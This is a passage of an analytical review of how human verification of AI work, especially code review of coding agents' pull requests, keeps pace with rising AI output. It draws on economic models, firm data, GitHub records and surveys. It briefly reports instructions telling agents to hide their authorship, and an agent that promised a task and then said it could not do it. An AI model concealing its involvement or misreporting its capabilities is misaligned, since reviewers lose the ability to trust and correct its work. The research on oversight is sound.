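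The paper tests the model's predictions about where AI does the work, using workflow orderings generated by a GPT model and records of AI use across occupations. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent, and AI did a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results support the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but they do not measure how long people spend checking a chain or how many errors they miss.

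### When unchecked output goes into use

In the layered model, unreviewed output is worthless, so nobody gains by using it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that firms can use it anyway. They compare two costs for every kind of task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

*wD*/*S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *D* is the delay before the true result becomes known, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. The delay raises the cost even if reading the proposal takes an hour, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome all that time.

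In this model, a firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a human worker, and it can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget. The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. If the first share rises from 40% to 80% while the second stays at 50%, the gap goes from −10 to 30 percentage points. Even when the gap is negative, some of the automated tasks may be ones that nobody can afford to check, which the model terms the runaway risk zone.

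In the model, as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100%, while the share that people can verify stays the same unless experience, wages, delays or budgets change. Experience comes from practice and fades without it. If automation halves the practice people get and no training replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. With a fixed amount of human oversight, alignment, meaning how closely agents follow human intentions, settles at a lower level as the gap between the share of tasks worth automating and the share people can verify widens.

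Much of this depends on the model's assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people do less routine work as AI does more. For AI that checks other AI, they add a large penalty for shared blind spots, so the model cannot show whether such checking works. They write that the gap is structurally destined to widen, but they prove this only for the case in which verification does not improve. They also list ways to improve it, including better monitoring tools and training through simulated practice.

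They also write that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the economic value of AI, but their production function does not imply this. It combines human steering with verified AI work at an elasticity of substitution of 1, where the layered model has no ceiling. If people can verify a constant share of tasks, ten times as many agents supply ten times as much verified work. The limit on net output comes from a separate assumption, that unverified work by misaligned agents uses up resources. For a given level of alignment, these losses grow in proportion to the number of agents while output grows more slowly, so the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

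The predicted drift towards unverified deployment comes from firms' incentives. A firm spends more on verification until the cost of additional checking equals the liability it avoids. If it pays nothing for the harm its agents cause, it has little reason to check them. Firms also benefit from one another's verification tools and experience, so each is tempted to leave developing them to others. But if firms pay for harm, running more agents gives them a reason to check more. The drift therefore depends on weak liability as well as on cheap AI. The paper only sketches this part and leaves the full formal treatment to a later version.

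The paper has no empirical section and does not estimate what share of tasks people can afford to verify. It does cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the paper's concern that fewer juniors will gain experience, but it does not show that verification has become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to remain a human advantage in the long run, because they think unchecked agents would drain the economy. In a model by Pascual Restrepo (2025), however, AI eventually takes over every task that growth depends on, so the human bottleneck is temporary if verification is one of those tasks.

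*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models an evaluator who inspects work only if the reliability of inspection, multiplied by the difference in value between good and poor work, is at least the cost of inspecting. Suppose that difference is $100 and an inspection costs $20. At a reliability of 40%, inspection is worth $40, so the evaluator inspects. If better imitations reduce reliability to 10%, inspection is worth only $10 and the evaluator stops, even though poor work does as much harm as before. Good and poor work then earn the same reward, and producers who spend more time on quality leave the market.

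*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models a related problem in scientific peer review. When research takes a lot of effort to produce, the output itself helps distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones. Reducing that effort makes it easier for weaker researchers to imitate stronger ones, so readers can infer less about an author's ability from an unreviewed submission. The supply of review also varies in the model, because reviewers offer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. If they come to expect less from each submission, they may offer fewer hours just as more papers arrive.

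## Firm-level studies of coding agents and review time

The economic models leave open how firms respond when agents start to write much of their code. A firm can move people into review, let the queue grow, or approve changes after a quicker look. The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for these responses in companies' work records in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They have revised the paper as more data came in, and one of its main results has changed. Their draft of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms, and a revision of 14 November covers 655. The software writer Woodruff (2026) reports the revision's findings in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

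### How the study compares firms

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines personnel records, GitHub activity, calendar entries and tasks from the issue tracker Jira with logs of who uses the AI coding tools Copilot, Claude Code or Cursor. The August draft uses about 300 million events, such as commits and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish read the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing proprietary.

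All the firms are Jellyfish customers. Chen and Stratton's earlier analysis, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, used only clients that had opted into research. Woodruff presumes that companies paying for such analytics are more disciplined than most, so the results may not carry over to less organised firms.

Suppose one firm starts using agents in March, and its developers go from 100 pull requests a month to 130. Over the same months, a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 107. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 23 pull requests a month. Chen and Stratton use a staggered version, in which firms adopt agents at different times, so a firm that adopts in September can serve as a comparison for the March adopter until then.

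The estimate is right only if the two firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing to procurement. Before a company can use a new tool, it has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot. How long that takes varies a great deal between firms, and they argue that it plausibly has nothing to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is reasonable when the adoption date depends on paperwork, but less convincing when a firm adopts agents as part of a reorganisation, because the estimate then includes the effects of everything else that changed.

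*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies hiring, relies on procurement more directly. It compares firms with earlier and later contract reviews to estimate how the timing affected GitHub Copilot adoption and employment. Firms presumably have less control over when a review happens than over whether they adopt the tool afterwards.

Chen and Stratton treat a firm as an adopter from the day it starts using a tool, so their averages include engineers who never open it. They say this is probably why the coding gains they find are at the low end of recent estimates.

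### The August draft

Coding assistants had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three effects were significant.

The draft measures finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and resolved epics. Firms resolve an issue once its code is in production, and an epic once a whole project or feature is complete. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The estimates allow for a modest gain in output but rule out a rise of more than 12%, well below the 30% gain in code.

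Chen and Stratton also found no change in the average size of issues, measured by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. Bigger issues would have meant that firms were doing more work even though they resolved the same number. The study found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, it could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total headcount, but it could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

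When Jellyfish presented a preliminary version, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it suggested several reasons why faster coding might not produce more features. Teams may be waiting for requirements or design decisions, spending the saved time on testing and cleaning up old code, or using AI mostly for low-risk maintenance. It may also be too early to see the effect. None of these explanations depends on a shortage of reviewers, and Jellyfish said at the time that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. The earlier post on assistants offers little evidence that engineers moved to higher-level work, since the share of their tasks that consisted of coding work suited to AI rose from 54% to 55%.

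The argument that review is the cause therefore depends on how review changed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August draft, reports that after firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. Reviewers asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. Pull requests did not get significantly larger. The share of workers who did some reviewing rose by 14%.

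### The November revision

The revision adds five months of data, up to August 2026. Woodruff puts the total at 445 million events from 720,542 engineers, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same counts of engineers and firms. The added months matter because agents were spreading quickly. Agents drafted 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March, when the August draft's data end, and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

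| Change after firms adopted agents | August draft, 718 firms | November revision, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November revision's estimate for resolved issues is above the top of the August draft's plausible range. This could be because agents improved, firms learned to use them, or the sample now includes different firms. Whatever the cause, the August draft's finding that agents leave output flat may already be out of date. In both versions, finished work grew less than the supply of pull requests. In the November revision, firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request than before.

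Woodruff reports that firms also moved labour from coding to review, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%. The layered model of software production in the previous section held human effort at the later stages fixed, but these firms increased their review effort. Even so, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer.

The 58.5% figure probably measures the time from a reviewer's first response to approval, including the hours or days the author takes to revise. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more working time on each of 35.7% more pull requests, total review labour would have more than doubled. It rose by 43.4%, or only about 6% per pull request. Most of the added delay therefore seems to be waiting, though this depends on how the revised paper measures labour.

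Adding people did not shorten the queue, possibly because people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. Woodruff writes that they carried out 82.8% of reviews, and gives a figure of 17.2% for reviewers "selected at random". The second figure could be a benchmark, meaning that a randomly chosen colleague would know the code 17.2% of the time. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. On both readings, most reviews come from a limited group. A firm can assign more engineers to review in a week, but they need longer to learn an unfamiliar part of the system.

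### More drafts or worse drafts

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both the amount of code that developers produce and its quality, and either change can create a review bottleneck. More drafts give reviewers more to read, and worse drafts need more comments and another round of revision. Pipeline Mag argues that quality is the main problem, because pull requests stayed the same size while the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled.

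An increase in pull requests could by itself cause delays as long as those in the data, so the delays don't prove that the drafts got worse. Suppose that, in the simple queue from the section on arithmetic, reviewers were busy half the time before their firm adopted agents. With 35.7% more pull requests, they would be busy 68% of the time, and the average request would take 56% longer from submission to the end of review. The starting point of half is arbitrary, and the firms also added review labour, which would shorten the wait.

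The rise in the share of pull requests sent back is harder to explain by volume. Before adoption, reviewers asked for changes on 13 of every 100 pull requests. In the August draft, those 100 became 123 after adoption, and reviewers asked for changes on about 31. If 100 of the 123 were as good as before, 13 of them would be sent back, and the other 18 would have to come from the 23 extra requests. Reviewers would then be sending back more than three-quarters of the extra requests. It seems more likely that many ordinary pull requests got worse, or that reviewers became stricter. If standards and the quality of pull requests had stayed the same, overloaded reviewers should write fewer comments on each request, because they would have less time for it.

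The stable size of pull requests is weaker evidence than it seems. Jellyfish says its earlier research found 18% more code in AI-assisted pull requests. If only some of a firm's requests involved AI, its average would rise by much less than 18%, and the study might not detect the increase. Size is also a poor measure of how hard a change is to review, especially when no human author can explain it.

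The choice between the two explanations affects what firms should do. According to Pipeline Mag, Chen and Stratton write that if AI acts through quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". That seems too strong as a general rule, because more hours of competent review still produce more approved changes, even if each draft takes longer to judge. Developers can also check their agent's work before they submit it, which Woodruff recommends along with a limit on the size of changes.

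By March 2026, nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools, but people still wrote most of the review comments.

### Stricter approval rules

Reviewers might also be sending back more changes because their firms told them to be more careful. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Only one senior colleague on the project could approve changes, and that colleague looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

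Such a rule could produce most of the pattern in the data. Pull requests would wait longer because fewer people could approve them, and a senior engineer worried about another outage would probably ask for more changes, even if the code was as good as before. If many firms introduced such rules soon after adopting agents, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would count the effect of the rules as an effect of AI. But this account comes from only one of 21 interviews, which is not enough to establish how common the rules are.

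Review rules are also partly a response to poor code. This company introduced its rule because AI-generated commits had already caused outages, so worse drafts led indirectly to the delay. Such a rule can still be excessive. A firm that reacts to two outages by sending every change through one person may lose more from waiting than it would from an occasional fault.

Bug reports can partly test whether reviewers became stricter or drafts got worse. Fewer bugs should reach users if reviewers became stricter with code that was as good as before, and more should if drafts got worse and review did not change. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November revision, although the estimate was a slight fall. That fits a mixture of worse drafts and more careful review, but it also fits changes in both that are too small for the data to detect. Woodruff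 adds that the paper has no data on incidents and that a count of bugs in Jira is a poor measure of outages.

Woodruff had written that most teams with too much to review end up approving changes as a formality, but changed position after reading the figures in the revision. They showed that review at these firms became slower and involved more comments, and Woodruff now describes it as a safeguard that works under heavy load. More comments do not prove that reviewers catch more faults, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with a general shift to automatic approval.

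A better test would use the dates when firms changed their rules. If delays jumped when a firm changed its rules, well after it had adopted agents, the new rules would be the more likely cause. If reviewers also asked for more changes at firms that kept their old rules, the more likely cause would be the drafts themselves.

### Two projections for 2031

The November revision ends with a simulation of the next five years. According to Woodruff, if review continues at its current pace, software output is 57.8% higher in 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case.

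The levelling off is the same kind of ceiling as in the layered model. The simulation estimates where the ceiling lies but does not test whether it exists. The results also depend on how quickly coding improves over five years, and coding tools have changed a great deal in less time.

Woodruff worries about how managers will interpret the larger number. A firm can cut approval times by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by approving more changes automatically, and a chart of approval times doesn't show which it did.

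### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues follow individual developers instead of firms. They combine public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of which tools each developer used. The data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026.

The study compares developers who adopted an agent with developers from an earlier period, because many apparent non-adopters in the same period may have been using AI privately. For example, it might match someone who started using an agent in the second week of May 2025 with someone from the same week of May 2024 whose activity over the previous 12 weeks was similar. The matched developer must also have been similarly active on the adoption date itself. People often adopt a new tool just as they start a burst of work, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole burst to the tool.

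Several checks support the design. The two groups were on similar paths before adoption. The team ran a placebo test on coding tools without AI and compared its autocomplete estimates with those from a field experiment on the same tool. The measured gains followed the release dates of major models. The remaining worry is that some developers adopt a tool because they already plan to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a mandate to double output, raises a related problem. Developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so causation between AI use and output can run in either direction.

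Developers who used all three generations of tools increased their activity by very different amounts, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These effects are far larger than those in the August draft, where commits rose by 20%. Part of the difference is that Demirer and colleagues measure people who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over whole firms. The gains were also larger for less active developers, and public GitHub includes many hobby projects. Pipeline Mag reports different figures for the Demirer study, presumably from a later revision, with more than 500,000 developers and gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases. The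 gain in releases is the same in both sets of figures, so the gap between writing and releasing code is wider in Pipeline Mag's.

### How much of the fall review can explain

The best-known result, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, somewhat overstates the loss. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers calculated no release effect for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software. The 30% combines 10% from autocomplete and 20% from supervised agents. Commits rose by 140% with those two tools alone, so the comparison for the same tools is 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

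Most of the drop in growth between lines of code and releases happens before any colleague could review the work. Lines rose 17-fold and commits less than threefold, which implies that the average commit became about six times as long. Developers may have bundled more code into each commit, or the agents may have written longer code for the same purpose. Some of the drop may also come from developers checking an agent's edits themselves, but the data do not show how long those checks take.

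Review by other people can affect output only after a pull request exists, so it can explain only the gap between the 2.5-fold rise in pull requests and the 1.3-fold rise in releases. That gap is large, but testing, coordination and the decision about when to release also contribute to it. Many developers on public GitHub work alone and need nobody's approval. Release counts can also miss increases in useful work, because releases vary in size. If a project releases one version a month and doubles the number of improvements in each, it doubles its useful work while its release count stays the same.

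Timing may also explain some of the gap. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to ship, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. If releases are only delayed, they should catch up, whereas a lasting shortage of reviewers would keep the gap open.

Review explains even less of what happened to apps after their release. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on four marketplaces. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly on Google Play and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a small audience.

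These apps had already passed whatever review they faced, so a shortage of reviewers cannot be why nobody used them. The paper suggests that the extra apps may be poor, or that people need time to find and adopt new ones, but its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Faster review would do little about either problem, though more careful review might have stopped some of the apps if they are poor. Apps in public marketplaces are a special case, however, and the study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where somebody has usually asked for a feature before anyone writes it.

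The two studies support the review bottleneck to different degrees. Chen and Stratton observed review itself slowing down at firms where colleagues normally approve each other's work. Demirer and colleagues show that gains shrink as work moves toward release, with review as one of several reasons.

### Figures from companies that sell engineering tools

O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs from thousands of customer teams and found 59% more activity overall. At the median team, activity fell by 7% on the main branch, which holds the shared version of the code. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

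This looks like the same pattern, with much more code being written and less of it reaching the shared version. But the 59% covers all activity and the 7% describes a typical team, so a few very busy teams could account for most of the growth while the typical team saw little of it. The low success rate also points to an obstacle other than human review, because a failed build means the change failed an automated check, possibly before anyone looked at it.

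code-board's *The Review Bottleneck* states, without saying who measured it, that developers using AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, while review time rises by 91%. These widely circulated figures appear to come from a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells analytics on engineering teams, though some pages credit them to LinearB, which sells a similar product.

If merged pull requests nearly double while completed tasks rise by a fifth, each task now takes about 64% more pull requests, so merged pull requests are a poor measure of output. The 91% rise in review time is well above the 49% and 56.1% in the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper. A comparison between people who use AI and people who do not would also reflect existing differences between them, such as busier teams adopting the tools first. Analytics companies also have a commercial interest in the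 result, since customers who suspect a hidden bottleneck have a reason to buy software that finds it.

Some firms report no such trade-off. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) describes Imprint, a company where the average engineer merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier, and two teams merge ten times as many. Over the latest six months, incidents fell by 42% and critical incidents by 78%. These pull requests were all merged, so approval at Imprint kept up with a much larger increase than the average firm in the November revision faced.

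This is one company's account of its own success, and firms whose incidents went up are less likely to write about it. Smaller pull requests would also raise the number of merges without adding features. If Imprint's finished features grew nearly as fast as its merges, it would be an exception to the average in Chen and Stratton's data, and its way of handling small changes would be worth testing at other firms.

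## What public pull-request records show

In public GitHub records, agent-written pull requests often merge sooner than human ones, many of them within minutes and without comments. This seems to conflict with Chen and Stratton's finding that review slowed down at the firms they studied after developers began using coding agents. Much of the difference comes from who opens and merges the public pull requests, and from what GitHub records.

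### How researchers find agent-written changes

GitHub does not reliably show whether an agent wrote a change, so researchers look for traces. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", for the bot account of the agent Devin, and for text that credits Claude as a co-author. Many later studies rely on the resulting dataset, AIDev.

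A larger version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on 1 August 2025. It also includes comments, reviews, edits and a timeline of events for 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects that more than a hundred GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that 21,799 of these 33,596, or 65%, came from OpenAI's Codex, which was released in mid-May 2025. An average over this subset therefore mostly describes Codex in its first eleven weeks.

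A few projects also supply most of the data. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Russo finds that 404 projects with at least ten agent pull requests each account for 83% of the subset. Russo estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open, even after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and other visible factors.

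Public pull-request records omit private code and agent use that leaves no trace. Developers can turn off the line that credits an agent, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives examples of instructions telling agents never to add it. More than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits, though some may have set up an agent without using it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cautions that projects with no visible traces may use agents heavily.

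Hidden AI use also distorts the human side of any comparison between human and AI pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, about one in six, because bots or AI agents had written them.

A maintainer who reads every line of a pull request and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who merges it without reading it.

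### Why Codex changes closed so fast

The 2025 AIDev paper compared about 7,100 agent pull requests with about 6,600 human ones from projects with more than 500 stars. Accepted changes from Codex took a median of 18 minutes to merge after opening, compared with 3.9 hours for human changes. Li and colleagues call this a tenfold cut in review time, and the medians differ by a factor of 13. Codex changes were also rejected faster, in 2.4 hours compared with 27.6 for human ones. But accepted changes from GitHub Copilot's agent took 17.2 hours. Copilot opens its pull request before it starts work, but this explains little of the wait because it finishes half its jobs within 13 minutes.

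Codex may have had easier work than the human developers. Documentation made up 21% of its pull requests, compared with 8% of theirs, and tests made up 9%, compared with 3%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also suggests that developers may give Codex better-defined tasks.

The size of the changes does not explain the speed. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) looked at Codex pull requests that included tests. Across all closed ones, the median change was 133 lines and the median time to closing was less than a minute. Among those linked to an issue in the project's tracker, the median change was only 103 lines, but closing took almost 18 hours. These may take longer because the tasks are harder or because other people take more interest in them.

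There is also little sign that Codex's code was unusually good. Projects accepted 65% of its pull requests, compared with 77% of human ones. Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's later quality.

The strongest evidence is that some agent pull requests were not properly reviewed after they opened. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 agent pull requests and found that 28.3% merged in under a minute. By their figures, about 98% of these instant merges came from Codex. The instant-merge rate was 42.9% for Codex and 0.1% for Copilot. These merges were smaller than other changes and touched important configuration files less often, but their median size was still 68 changed lines,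 which is too much code to review properly in under a minute.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a similar contrast among 364 merged agent pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. Reviewers left visible feedback or made visible edits of their own on 1 of the 167 pull requests from Codex and 29 of the 49 from Copilot.

Someone may still have read the code earlier. Russo points out that Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. That developer often merges the change too. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones were merged by their submitter.

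A developer can read Codex's work and decide to keep it before opening a pull request, then merge it seconds later. In that case the recorded time covers only the opening and merging, so the 18-minute figure is a poor measure of review time for many Codex changes. The public record doesn't show whether the developer read the code before opening the pull request.

### Who takes part in review

In May 2026, Duma and colleagues reported that 20,621 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the popular subset, or 61.4%, had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 7,625 had comments only from AI agents and 1,316 only from humans. The remaining 4,034, or 31.1%, had both. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for this last group, which does not match its own counts.)

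They also compared agent and human pull requests within a smaller set of projects that had both:

| Recorded review | Agent changes, all popular projects | Agent changes, shared projects | Human changes, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, agent changes were slightly more likely than human ones to have a recorded review. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent changes and 30.8% of human ones. In the other projects, 74% of agent changes had no recorded review. The headline figure of 61.4% therefore reflects both which projects used agents and how people treated agents' code.

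In the shared projects, about a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests. Giving such instructions takes a person's time, but it does not show that the person has evaluated the code.

The split between human and AI reviewers is less certain than the share of pull requests with no review. Duma and colleagues counted 39,122 comments on agent changes, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev lists 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on specific lines of code separately, so they seem to have left both out. Russo counted reviews as well as comments and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests drew at least one from an account other than the author's, so about 60% had none. But in the smaller 2025 sample, Li and colleagues found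 that 21.8% of agent pull requests had been reviewed only by humans, compared with 3.9% in the May 2026 study. The samples differ in popularity and date, but some of that gap probably comes from which records each study counted.

### Review became more common after 2025

AIDev covers a period when many developers were trying agents for the first time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects with agent activity for longer. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests.

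Merging also slowed. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Over the same period, the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Agent pull requests went from merging more than ten times as fast as human ones to about three times as fast.

This recorded human review often comes from the developer who launched the agent. In the average project, that developer was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests, while the author was the only participant for 21.5% of human ones. People other than the submitter took part in 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones. By this count, which treats the developer as the author, independent review is much rarer for agent pull requests. Counting the agent as the author makes the developer a second reader and raises the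 share with independent review to 65.5%, well above the human figure.

Treating the developer as a reviewer is reasonable for finding defects if the developer actually reads the code, but less so for spreading knowledge of the code, since no colleague takes part.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with detected AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to have a formal review by another person. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among people running fleets of agents, fewer than 30% of pull requests had such a review. These results suggest that a few people who submit many changes account for much of the missing review. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, which may mean that reviewers paid less attention, though longer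 changes would lower that number even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

### What happens after a reviewer comments

Dao and colleagues distinguish agent pull requests that merge at once from those that need discussion. Agents sometimes abandon the second kind after feedback. The researchers count a pull request as abandoned if a person commented on it, nobody added a commit in the following 14 days, and the project rejected it.

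By this definition, the abandonment rate was 3.8% among 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, or about 90 cases. That is too few to support the paper's claim that agents frequently fail at this stage. The true rate may be higher, because the definition leaves out pull requests that stayed open with no further work. Codex had the highest rate, at 10%. Some agents cannot respond to review comments by themselves, so the developer may have given up in some of these cases.

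*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Ehsani and colleagues, who examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. They found that the main reasons for rejection included abandonment by reviewers, duplicate pull requests, and failed builds or tests. Ignoring a change takes almost no effort for a project short of reviewers, while writing detailed feedback is wasted effort if nobody acts on it.

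To help projects avoid wasted effort, Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests would attract the most comments and reviews, using only information available when they are opened. Flagging the 20% that the model ranks highest would catch 69% of the most demanding ones. The size of the change was the most useful predictor, so a maintainer could ask for a smaller change before reading any code. However, the number of comments is only a rough guide to how long review takes.

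A larger study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 278,790 review threads, each attached to one block of changed code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments per thread over AI-written code than over human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) cites this figure.

Of the conversations, 6,519 (2.3%) began with a person reviewing agent-written code, and more than half began with an AI reviewer. The average conversation among humans had 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase brings it to about 1.97, or about one extra comment for every five conversations. Some of the extra comments may be automatic replies from the agent, which take less effort to write than to read.

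A few conversations were much longer. In one that ran to 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then said it could not create pull requests.

Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their accounts, so they probably counted many changes from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-written. Their figure therefore mostly describes agents with their own accounts, and it comes from 300 projects that already used AI reviewers. It also doesn't measure time, and one difficult question can take much longer to answer than several short replies.

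### Why firms see longer reviews

The public studies, which use AIDev, compare agent changes with human changes, while Chen and Stratton's company study compares firms before and after they adopted agents. After adopting agents, a project could merge their changes in 20 minutes while the time to merge human changes rises from five hours to eight. Comparing agent changes with human changes would show that agent changes are faster, even though review of human changes has slowed since adoption.

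Waiting times from public records also leave out changes that nobody has closed. AIDev's records of agent changes stop at the end of July 2025, but Russo collected the outcomes of human changes in June 2026, which gave slow human changes many more months to close. When Russo applied the same end date to both, 8% of the closed human changes counted as still open.

Public projects and firms also differ in the people involved. In the projects Russo compared, owners or members launched 44% of agent pull requests and outsiders launched about 4%. Many public projects let owners merge their own changes. At firms, a colleague normally has to approve a change, so more changes lengthen the queue unless reviewers work faster or the firm assigns more reviewers.

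Developers also have different reasons to review. Someone who maintains a small tool for personal use loses little by merging a faulty change and fixing it later. At a company, the same mistake may cause an outage for paying customers. Popular open-source projects also have users to protect, but their maintainers can leave a change unanswered, which a colleague at a company usually cannot do.

The later public data are closer to what the firms experienced. The time for human pull requests rose from five hours to eight, or about 60%, which is close to the 56.1% increase in review time in Chen and Stratton's November revision. But Agarwal and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without agents, so they cannot tell how much of the slowdown agents caused.

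## What reviewers report in surveys and interviews

Pull-request records show when someone approved a change but not how carefully they read it, so researchers have to ask. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. The researchers do not name the company but call it their own, and all of them worked at Microsoft during the study.

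The team began with interviews, mostly working down a list of the busiest reviewers in two very large codebases, then adding people who used AI for review in ways the first group did not. It turned the main themes into survey questions. In July and August 2026, it emailed the survey to 28,130 people chosen at random from those who had commented on code in the previous six weeks, and 9% gave usable answers.

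Each respondent saw only some of the questions. About 40% saw the workload questions, and only those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared the present with the past. So 825 people said whether keeping up had become harder, and only about 240 to 320 answered each of the other comparison questions.

### More to read, and less careful reading

Over the previous six weeks, 62% had found it difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of code to review, while 18% disagreed. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% found keeping up harder and 22% found it easier. Respondents also compared how often they ran into particular problems:

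| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
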